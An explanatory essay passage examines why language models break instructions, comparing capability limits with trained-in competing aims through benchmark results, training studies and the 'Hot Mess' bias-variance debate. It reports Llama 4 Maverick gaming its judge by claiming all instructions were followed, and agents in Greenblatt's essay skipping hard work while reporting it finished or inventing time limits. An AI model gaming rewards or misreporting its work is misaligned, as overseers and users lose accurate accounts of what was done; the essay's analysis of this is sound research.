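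### Newer models

The largest gains in Vasileva's test came between generations. GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint in 18.8% of its answers, GPT-5.4 Pro in 23.2% and GPT-5.5 in 64.2%. Scores for Anthropic's models rose more steadily, from 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 had four times the token allowance of the others. With the same allowance, it would probably have scored below Sonnet 4.5. Opus is also Anthropic's more powerful line, so the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 changes both the generation and the model line.

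OpenAI's jump is harder to explain away, but nobody outside the company can attribute it to size, because OpenAI does not publish these models' parameter counts and a new generation may also differ in its training data, its post-training and how long it reasons before answering.

GPT-5.2 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts it failed, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.2's joint rate to about 32% and GPT-5.5's to about 68%, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 37. The refused prompts were probably harder than average, so this 8-point change may overstate how much refusals contributed to the gap. Most of the improvement comes from following the instructions more often rather than refusing less, though its cause is unknown.

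GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open models, come close to a controlled experiment. According to Goldstein and colleagues, they share the same base model and differ only in post-training. The later one did worse on LIFT, with an overall score of 0.73 against 0.82. Other recent releases also scored below their predecessors:

| Earlier and later model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
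|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.71 and 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 and 0.87 | 0.72 and 0.65 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.78 and 0.60 |

Most of the losses are in prompts where every constraint applies to the whole document, as the shop's rules apply to the whole reply. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both scored 0.71 on these prompts, although GPT-5.5 scored much higher than nano when constraints applied to single sections.

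These scores are weighted averages over individual constraints, so they can't be compared with Vasileva's joint rates. The judge model is also lenient. In one check, it accepted 45 of the 78 answers that human annotators had rejected. That inflates the scores, but it should do so for old and new models alike, and the drops are larger than the margins of error. The GLM pair is good evidence that post-training can make instruction following much worse even when the number of parameters stays the same.

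ComplexIF also shows that gains between model generations are uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved on Sonnet 4.5. But Qwen3.6 27B, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.5 27B, was the best open model, and with thinking off it matched both Sonnets with thinking on.

### OpenAI's own comparison

OpenAI has tested several generations of its models against its Model Spec, which describes how it wants them to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. In one, a developer tells the assistant to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three to choose from, so the assistant complies with the spec only if it writes one. The shop's assistant has to make the same kind of choice when a customer asks for a date.

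| Model | Share of responses that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance rose until GPT-5 and then levelled off. With 596 prompts, the two-point fall from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance. Models that think before answering did better than the Instant models released around the same time, by seven points in the GPT-5 generation and by three points later. The series ends before GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from it whether that model's jump in Vasileva's test extends to ordinary requests.

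Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are mostly simple, the average does not weight clauses by importance, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since it trained the older models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also had the highest score.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to its work on instruction following, safety, factuality and other qualities, which is closer to targeted training than to size. The company presumably knows what it changed, but it doesn't separate the effects of training and size, and it has some reason to credit its own deliberate work.

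### The reliability a long list needs

Whatever produces the gains, one can calculate how large they have to be. If errors are independent, a joint rate of $T$ over $k$ rules requires a per-rule rate of

$$p = T^{1/k}$$

| Joint rate wanted | Per-rule rate with 10 rules | Per-rule rate with 100 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.30% | 99.31% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 99.89% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.99% |

For a joint rate of 90% on $k$ rules, a model's error rate per rule can be at most about $0.105/k$, which is 1.05% for ten rules and 0.105% for a hundred. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model handle a list about ten times as long at the same joint rate. Raising the joint rate for ten rules from 90% to 99% also takes roughly a tenfold cut.

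The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same as the list grows, but in Vasileva's test it rose. Progress on short lists can therefore overstate progress on long ones. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the error rate fell about twentyfold on single constraints (from 31.6% to 1.6%), but only about fourfold with eight constraints (from 76.7% to 19.8%) and less than twofold with twelve (from 84.7% to 47.0%). A developer who wants lists ten times as long has to cut errors tenfold on the long lists themselves.

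The second part of Xu and colleagues' benchmark tests constraints more like the shop's, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope. Models met 90.6% of these individually. To follow ten such rules together 90% of the time, they would have to cut their error rate per rule from 9.4% to 1.05%, about ninefold. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is closer, but it also wrote these tasks and was one of the three judges.

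### Whether demands keep pace

One optimistic conclusion from this arithmetic is that breaches will become rare in prompts with about ten rules if developers can cut errors ninefold, and then tenfold again. The shop has ten rules, and the agent prompts that Qi and colleagues collected averaged about twelve constraints. Models will still fail on lists of a thousand rules, but few people will write such lists.

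A pessimist would reply that people ask more of a model that can do more. The shop may give its assistant the whole staff handbook once the assistant reliably follows ten rules. It may also let the assistant book vans and issue refunds, and the rules would then apply to every step instead of just one reply. Even with the original ten rules, an assistant that writes 100 replies a day has 1,000 chances to break a rule. If it follows each rule 98.95% of the time, it would break about ten a day, and at 99.89% it would break about one.

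Falling scores on new benchmarks are poor evidence for the pessimistic view. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF because models had outgrown the older tests, and they designed it to allow more constraints to be added as models improve. Even the best models will always fail parts of such a test. It would be more informative to track real system prompts from year to year, recording both how many rules they contain and how often assistants break them.

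The optimists have the better argument for a fixed job such as answering questions about sofas, because the list of rules is short and the error rate can still fall. But when agents work for hours without supervision, the pessimists' argument is stronger, because the number of chances to fail grows with the length of the work.

But the optimistic forecast also holds only if the error rate falls for every rule, and an average can hide a rule that doesn't improve. Suppose next year's model follows nine of the shop's ten rules 99.99% of the time, but follows the tenth, which forbids promising a delivery date, only 80% of the time. It would average 98% across the rules, but a fifth of its replies would still promise a date.

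## What targeted training fixes and what that shows

If next year's assistant still promises Fridays, its developer can train it specifically to follow rules like the shop's. InstructGPT is a famous precedent. In 2022, people preferred this small post-trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. According to Kutomanov, Ouyang and colleagues trained it on answers people wrote and then on people's ratings.

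GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the InstructGPT model it was compared with, so being too small can't explain why people liked its answers less. They probably did so because GPT-3 continued the text of a request, while InstructGPT answered it. This supports the existence of an intent gap but doesn't establish it, because the training may have brought out an ability that both models already had or taught InstructGPT something that GPT-3 had never learned.

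### Training without instructions

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to remove anything from the training that could have taught the ability. Developers usually train models to follow instructions using pairs of instructions and good answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 1,030 such pairs, deleted the instructions and trained Llama-2-7B on the answers alone. The data then contained almost nothing about how an answer should relate to a request.

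A judge model compared each model's answers with those of a copy trained on full request-answer pairs. An equally good model would win half of these comparisons. The pretrained model won 2.4%, and the model trained on answers alone won 43.3%. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. Fewer than 10% of the training answers began by restating the request, which might have shown the model how requests relate to answers. OLMo's win rate hardly changed when Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these restatements.

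The pretrained models could already match answers to requests. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to a different request 80.4% of the time, and training on full pairs of requests and answers did not improve this rate (77.4%). But the pretrained model did not tend to answer requests. Such a model might follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe.

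Even training on mostly irrelevant answers helped. Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from titles won 22.9% of its comparisons, and such models still wrote recipes and biographies on request. Training on school maths problems gave a win rate of 23.7%, on short Python programs 16.9% and on recipes 14.6%. Training on records of chess games gave no improvement.

Hewitt and colleagues also reached 24.4% by adjusting the pretrained model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model gradually more likely to stop, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of them depends on what the user asked for, so the ability to tailor a response to the request must have come from the pretrained model.

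These results would be less surprising if Llama 2's pretraining data already contained instructions with answers, and nobody outside Meta can rule that out. But OLMo's developers did not include any on purpose, and its results were similar.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four newer models. They also added refusals to the training answers, each explaining the policy behind it, without showing the models the dangerous requests being refused. With enough of these examples, the models refused dangerous requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with answers. The shop's assistant must similarly recognise that a question about a sofa falls under a rule about delivery dates.

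These results are strong evidence, by the Codex test, that pretrained models have a latent ability to follow ordinary instructions. But training on the instructions as well as the answers mattered more when a request contained several requirements. On 500 such requests, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the individual requirements after training on instruction-answer pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

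One of these requests asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The Llama trained on answers alone put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Training on pairs removed about a quarter of Llama's failures and a fifth of Gemma's, but it could have either taught the models a skill or made them give such details more weight.

### Rewarding compliance

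Training for compound instructions now lets the model practise on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers take ordinary requests and attach several constraints to each.
2. The model writes a batch of answers to every prompt.
3. A program or a judge model checks each answer against each constraint.
4. A formula turns the checks into a reward, and the parameters shift towards the answers that scored better than others in their batch.

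Pyatkin and colleagues built their prompts from templates such as "at most N sentences" and kept a list of constraints that conflict. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took existing answers and looked for constraints the answers already met, such as a number of paragraphs. This let them attach far more constraints to a request than earlier datasets had. Yun He, Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025), the Meta team that introduced AdvancedIF, had people write the prompts and a language model write a checklist of criteria for each.

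Training can reward an answer by its per-constraint rate, which gives credit for partial compliance, or by its joint rate, which gives credit only for complete compliance. The sofa reply would score 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second. Guo and colleagues rewarded the share of constraints met, Pyatkin and colleagues used a weighted sum, and the AdvancedIF team rewarded only answers that met every criterion.

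An all-or-nothing reward matches what the shop wants, but it gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer in a batch fails. Pyatkin and colleagues had their model write 16 answers per prompt. If each answer has a 5% chance of being faultless, about 56% of these batches will contain at least one faultless answer. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 2% will.

This kind of reward therefore mostly strengthens something the model already does occasionally, so a gain from it is better evidence of a latent ability than a gain from copying other models' answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can master easy prompts first and then begin to succeed on harder ones it couldn't manage before.

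AdvancedIF compares two rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model passed 58.1% of the paper's test when it was rewarded only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6% when it was rewarded for the share of criteria it met. The paper suggests that the stricter reward makes the model attend to every criterion. But after training with the share reward, the model's pass rate on single requests with many constraints fell from 60.7% to 49.8%, while in conversations where earlier instructions still applied, the same reward beat the stricter one by eight points. Partial credit doesn't explain both results, so the comparison deserves little weight.

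A model can also learn to get higher rewards without following instructions any better. Early in the project, Llama 4 Maverick began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge model into giving high rewards. In response, the team trained a better judge on human verdicts and added a criterion against such remarks.

### What models gained

Both teams started from models that had already received post-training:

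| Model and study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues | IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues | IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the AdvancedIF team | AdvancedIF | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the AdvancedIF team | MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the AdvancedIF team | IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |

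Tülu was trained on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. Its pass rate on IFBench constraints about individual words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also worked better than training on prompts with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

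Llama 4 Maverick improved most on dialogues that test whether the model follows its system prompt, which is where the shop would want improvement. Its pass rate there rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. But Surge supplied the prompts for both the training and the AdvancedIF test, so the test was close to the model's training data. The improvement on MultiChallenge amounts to about eight of its 273 cases, which could easily be chance.

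Long lists of constraints remained very difficult after training. Guo and colleagues built a test with four levels of difficulty and trained Llama-3.1-8B on their 30,000 examples. On the hardest level, the model satisfied every constraint in 4.5% of its answers after fine-tuning and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Meta's post-trained version of the same model scored 3.5%, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 13.5%.

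The scores differ by multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts per level. If so, the gap between 3.5% and 6.5% is six answers. Targeted training may well have helped this model more than a larger size would have, but over 90% of its answers still broke at least one constraint.

### Constraints at the expense of the task

The training that improved Tülu's compliance also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example of what this kind of training can do. A user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and wants at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted phrases. The model just repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions flower prices.

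Many models put the task first when it competes with a constraint. This training reversed that priority by giving constraints more weight, as the intent explanation would predict. But a user who sets constraints still wants the question answered. An assistant that avoided promising delivery dates by ignoring questions about deliveries would follow the shop's rule but be no use to the customers who asked.

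Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a second reward for answering the request well. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed fairly high at 86.1%, but IFBench reached only 30%, so the gain on unfamiliar constraints shrank from 19 points to fewer than five. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the balanced run used half as many answers per prompt and may have been shorter. Still, they suggest that Tülu had met many of the unfamiliar constraints by neglecting the task. If so, the training mostly didn't show that the model could meet those constraints and still answer the request well.

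### Training that lowers compliance

Some training makes a model more capable but less compliant. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test called MathIF from 420 maths problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 18,000 correct solutions, with long reasoning, that a stronger model had generated.

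The model's average score on maths benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the share of MathIF answers that met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning for correct answers then raised the maths score to 32.8% and left compliance nearly unchanged at 7.6%.

The size of this effect depends largely on one model. The other three lost at most about two percentage points, or roughly nine answers out of 420, but they had little to lose because they all started at 10% or below. Fine-tuning on reasoning made none of the four more compliant, though three became better at maths. The training therefore did not improve a general ability that also improves compliance. This counts against the simplest form of the hope that more capable models will follow instructions better.

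It is weaker evidence for an intent gap, because fine-tuning might have damaged the model's skill at writing to a specification, or long reasoning might have left the constraint too far from the answer. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by adding the word "Wait" whenever a small reasoning model tried to stop thinking. The model satisfied fewer constraints the more often they did this.

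Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's joint rate from 43.8% to 59.3%, eliminating more than a quarter of its failures. However, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could comply more often than it did by default, but complying seemed to interfere with solving the problem.

Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce compliance. Thinking raised pass rates on both ComplexIF and AdvancedIF. On AdvancedIF, the rate rose from 60.9% to 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 58.2% to 63.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference may come from what training rewarded. Fu and colleagues rewarded their models mainly for correct maths answers, whereas commercial developers presumably also reward theirs for following instructions, which would encourage a model to use its extra tokens to check the rules.

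*ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford, provides some support for this. It tested whether open reasoning models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language, format or length. The best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. A model that can answer in French can probably reason in French, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain all of these failures. Developers usually judge the final answer, which would give the model little incentive to follow instructions about its reasoning. However, compliance fell as the tasks became harder, which is consistent with a capability gap.

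### Did the training add an ability or bring one out?

Three checks help tell whether targeted training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one: how much data the training needs, whether the gains extend to new kinds of constraint, and whether the model before this training succeeds with a better prompt.

A pretrained model needs very little extra data to follow ordinary instructions. Training Llama-2-7B on a thousand answers without their questions made it nearly as good as training it on question-answer pairs. A recipe that included fixed changes to the probabilities of 15 words achieved part of the improvement. It is hard to believe that either method taught the model to understand requests.

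The studies of compound instructions used much more data. Pyatkin and colleagues created between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts for most of their experiments, and Guo and colleagues used 30,000 examples. These figures don't show how much the models needed, since researchers tend to use all the data they have. In a 2026 study by Mehta and colleagues, 1,000 expert examples brought a small model level with one about 60 times its size. This suggests that much less data may be enough, although a thousand good examples can still teach a model a new skill.

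**New kinds of constraint.** If training only teaches a model to give constraints more weight, the model should also follow unfamiliar ones better. Early instruction training had a similar effect on unfamiliar types of task. Kutomanov recounts that Wei and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on more than 60 tasks phrased as instructions, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types not included in that training.

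Tülu's results are more mixed. Training removed 59% of its failures on IFEval, which tests constraint types it had practised, but only 26% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar types. The difference may be partly because IFBench is harder. A 26% reduction is still substantial, but the model may simply have learned to count better. Pyatkin and colleagues chose their training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, including counting and copying, and IFBench requires the same skills.

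Two of their other experiments suggest it did learn specific skills. In one, they trained the model on limits between 20 and 40 sentences and tested it on limits between 1 and 20, and the training and test ranges differed similarly for other constraints. It did worse than a model trained on the tested range, though greater respect for constraints should have carried over from one range to the other. In the second experiment, they left out whole categories of constraint. Leaving out length or keywords lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out upper and lower case barely changed them.

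*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar mixture from training on five broad types of constraint. The trained model improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that the training didn't cover, but it improved more on the types that were covered. Both studies are consistent with the model learning to give constraints more weight in general and also gaining new skills for particular ones.

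**Better prompts.** An and colleagues gave pretrained models a few sample answers in the prompt, again without the requests. The models handled new requests about as well as when they saw complete pairs of requests and answers. Since this involved no further training, the models must already have been able to follow ordinary instructions, which agrees with the results on the amount of data.

Prompting has done much less for long lists of constraints. Guo and colleagues tried Divide-Verify-Refine, a method that splits a request into separate constraints, checks the answer against them and has the model revise it. Without the method, the standard post-trained Llama-3.1-8B met all the program-checked constraints in 11.4% of its answers on average. With it, the score fell to 7.0%. The version fine-tuned on *RECAST*'s examples scored 12.5%. Guo and colleagues present the gap between 7.0% and 12.5%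 as a win for training, but the fine-tuned version scored only about one point higher than the standard model did without the method.

Planning and self-correction didn't help much in Vasileva's tests either, which makes it less likely that models have a large latent ability to follow long lists of instructions. With rules given much earlier in a conversation, however, Epstein and colleagues eliminated 89% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures by repeating the requirements, without any training.

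### Training larger models

An intermediate view is that larger models still need targeted training, but less of it. A larger model would have learned more of the relevant skills in pretraining, and a few examples would be enough to make it use them. It might also apply what it learned to a wider range of rules.

An and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on answers alone. People judged 84% of the smaller model's answers acceptable, compared with 90% of the larger one's. The larger model also won 40.0% of comparisons with its counterpart trained on both instructions and answers, while the smaller model won 37.6% against its own counterpart. However, the larger model had also seen four times as many tokens in pretraining, so these differences don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

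Computation at answer time may combine with training in a similar way. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied their reward training directly to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering, it scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the run that started from Tülu 3 8B, a post-trained version of the same model. The two runs differ in starting point as well as reasoning, but the result fits the idea that training works better when the model can use more computation.

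Research on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, offers a clearer parallel. In 2024, researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, attacked language models of different sizes on classification tasks. Without defensive training, larger models tended to be only modestly harder to fool, and not reliably so. Training on examples of attacks took much less computation than increasing the model's size to gain robustness. What larger models learned from this training also carried over more readily to modified attacks.

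If instruction following shows the same pattern, each side would be partly right. Larger models would learn more from each training example, but a developer who relied on scale alone would still have an assistant that promises delivery dates. The parallel is imperfect, because an attacker looks for whatever weakness remains after training, while most of the shop's customers only want to know where their furniture is. Targeted training might therefore come closer to solving the shop's problem than it has to solving robustness.

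To test this directly, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same constraints and record how many examples each needs to reach, say, a 90% joint rate on unfamiliar constraints. If the intermediate view is right, that number should fall as models grow but stay above zero. If the largest models needed no examples, scale alone would have been enough. If the number barely changed with size, developers would have to repeat the full targeted training for every new model.

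## Random errors and errors with a direction

The furniture shop can't retrain the assistant it rents from a developer, but it can record which rules the assistant breaks. This record can help compare the two explanations without any claim about what the model is trying to do. If the assistant can't keep track of ten rules at once, its omissions should be scattered across the rules. If it can keep track of them but its training taught it to favour something else, it should mostly omit rules that conflict with what the training rewarded.

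Suppose two assistants answer a shop's customers under ten rules, and each breaks one rule in every reply. The first breaks a rule at random. The second always leaves out the order number, which it would have to look up in the shop's order system, and tells the customer that it has checked her order. Both have a per-constraint rate of 90% and a joint rate of zero. The shop could tell them apart after very few replies, because random errors would break the same rule in three consecutive replies only 1 time in 100. The second assistant's false claim also makes its work look better than it was.

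### Bias and variance

Statisticians usually divide error into bias and variance. If a model answers the same question many times, bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has bias, and one that gives different readings for the same object has variance.

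Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to study how capable AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether such systems would consistently pursue the wrong goal or would be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

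Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic test as passed or failed, and the same arithmetic works for the shop's rules. If an assistant keeps a rule with probability $q$, then

$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

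Incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a single rule, this equals the pass rate, $q$. For several rules, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

| Assistant | Average error | Average squared bias | Average variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one of the ten rules per reply, at random | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Always omits the order number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
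| Promises a date in 20% of replies and keeps the other nine rules | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 80% |

When the assistant that promises dates fails, it always breaks the same rule and pleases the customer, but its incoherence is 80% because it doesn't fail every time. Incoherence measures whether an error repeats, so it can't show whether the errors lean one way. A competing aim that overrides the rule one time in five produces a lot of variance, even if all the resulting errors lean in the same direction.

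### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question 30 times, collecting three answers with each of ten sets of sample questions. The questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also ran each of 500 software repair tasks 30 times and asked safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The main models, all current in mid-2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family.

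Their most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned longer or took more actions, in every task and for every frontier model. Since harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on the hardest questions too, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

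Something similar happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it consistently. People in a survey also judged more intelligent animals, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent, though this is evidence only of what people think.

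Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged $E$ of o4-mini's answers to the same GPQA question, the variance fell to roughly $1/E$ of the original, as theory predicts. If three-quarters of a model's error were variance, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance to about 9% of the remaining error. Averaging is less useful for agents, because many of their actions are irreversible. The shop can draft 32 replies and go with the majority, but this doesn't help if it has already sent a bad promise.

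If these results carry over to rules, long sessions should add random omissions to the consistent ones, and a larger model won't necessarily eliminate the random ones. On short prompts with many constraints, more of the errors seem to be bias, since the models in Vasileva's test tended to fail the same prompts on every retry.

### Bias without a competing aim

The main objection to using bias as a sign of misalignment is that inability can also cause bias. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed to the smallest models in the step-by-step task, which got stuck because they were too weak to follow the path. Their errors were consistent, but nobody would call this a propensity to stop in the wrong place.

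Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a behavioural tendency. That is true, and we can't separate the two from a record of behaviour alone. But the distinction matters a great deal to the shop. If its assistant consistently omits the order number because it can't search the order system, training it to prioritise order numbers won't help.

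RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about model size. RobertM says that larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments, and notes that incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the step-by-step task, showed a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. Neither of those measures the errors of a working language model, so RobertM's reading is fairer for instruction following. The dispute does not undermine the paper's more modest conclusion that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

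RobertM also objects to the word "incoherent", because it would apply almost completely to a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, even though such a model hardly ever errs. In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

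The finding about length has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing models more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, a larger allowance should have increased it. Models may instead reason for longer when they are already unsure, in which case length would be a symptom of their uncertainty.

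Variance may have several causes as well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes losing an early instruction, failing to look for available information, and weighing considerations wrongly. It proposes reinserting the instruction just before the decision, then giving the model a way to ask for information, and attributing any remaining failures to the model's values. Nobody has reported running this test on the paper's data. The critique also predicts that lost instructions explain most of the incoherence. That is plausible for long coding sessions but less so for multiple-choice questions, which contain no distant instruction to lose.

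The most important limitation for the two explanations is that the experiments by Hägele and colleagues provide little evidence on how common intent gaps are. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, because each had a clear correct answer. The shop suspects that training rewarded pleasing customers when the shop wanted its rules kept, which would be a gap of the second kind. Hägele and colleagues worry that such gaps would come to dominate where the training objective is poorly specified, because greater capability shrinks variance and the other part of the bias but not this part.

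### Rules that cannot all hold

Vasileva included 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". These prompts show which constraint models break when they can't meet them all. The pattern was far from random, and it was the same in all 15 models.

| Constraint usually kept | How often | Constraint usually given up | How often kept |
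|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include certain numbers or equations | 0–4% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% | Make sentences steadily longer | 0–7% |

Adding two to six compatible constraints hardly changed the result. Models still included the required words 82% to 89% of the time and avoided the banned letter at most 4% of the time.

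This is clear evidence of direction but not of an intent gap, because the Codex test requires that the model could have complied, and here no model could. Some of the choices are also sensible. An answer that includes "telephone" and avoids "e" everywhere else satisfies one constraint and breaks the other in a single word, which is probably what a careful person would write.

In 389 of the impossible prompts, the model faced a larger set of constraints that couldn't all be met, and it mostly met the easy ones. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% to 100% of the time, but hit an exact word count only 2% to 7% of the time. Constraints fail in roughly the same order in Vasileva's ordinary prompts. Developers seem to have had little reason to reward models for missing word counts, so difficulty is a better explanation for the direction of the errors.

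Two conflicts had the opposite result. One prompt banned the letter "r" and also set a puzzle about ordering animals such as rabbits, ravens and raccoons. Models solved the puzzle 33% of the time and avoided the letter 7% of the time, although they usually do much better at avoiding a letter, even with long lists of constraints. In the other conflict, models kept a pattern linking each sentence to the next 62% of the time and avoided repeating words 2% of the time.

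Vasileva suggests that models keep the constraint they have already done more work on. Another possibility is that training rewards solving the puzzle a user sets, and an answer about rabbits has to contain an "r". Each result comes from only three prompts, as Vasileva acknowledges, so neither explanation has much support yet.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

Errors in a model's reports about its own work are better evidence, because an accurate report is usually easy to write. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes agents that stop early and present the task as complete. He draws mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

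Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper and testing some further ideas. He told it that it was working autonomously and should complete the task thoroughly. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. The parts it skipped tended to be harder, more likely to go wrong and difficult for a program to check. Reports on such tasks often contained long lists of what the agent had done, sometimes with tick marks, and either omitted the skipped parts or mentioned them where a reader would easily miss them.

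When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. When an AI reviewer raised the same problem, the agent often made excuses, describing the missing part as future work or a documented limitation, or citing a time limit that did not exist. Even a hint from a human user had much more effect than the AI reviewer's criticism.

Greenblatt tentatively guesses that reinforcement learning rewarded this behaviour. On a task that is hard to check, an agent that attempts the difficult part and visibly fails may score worse than one that leaves it out and writes a confident summary. He suspects that the agents have learned a jumble of habits that make their work appear successful, and does not think that they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work.

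An agent's false reports are stronger evidence of a competing aim than the work it skips. It may skip the hardest parts because it can't do them, but writing "I did not run the second experiment" is easy. If the agent had lost track of what it had done, it should sometimes have reported finished work as unfinished. Almost all the errors Greenblatt describes instead make the agent's work look better, as we would expect if it had a competing aim.

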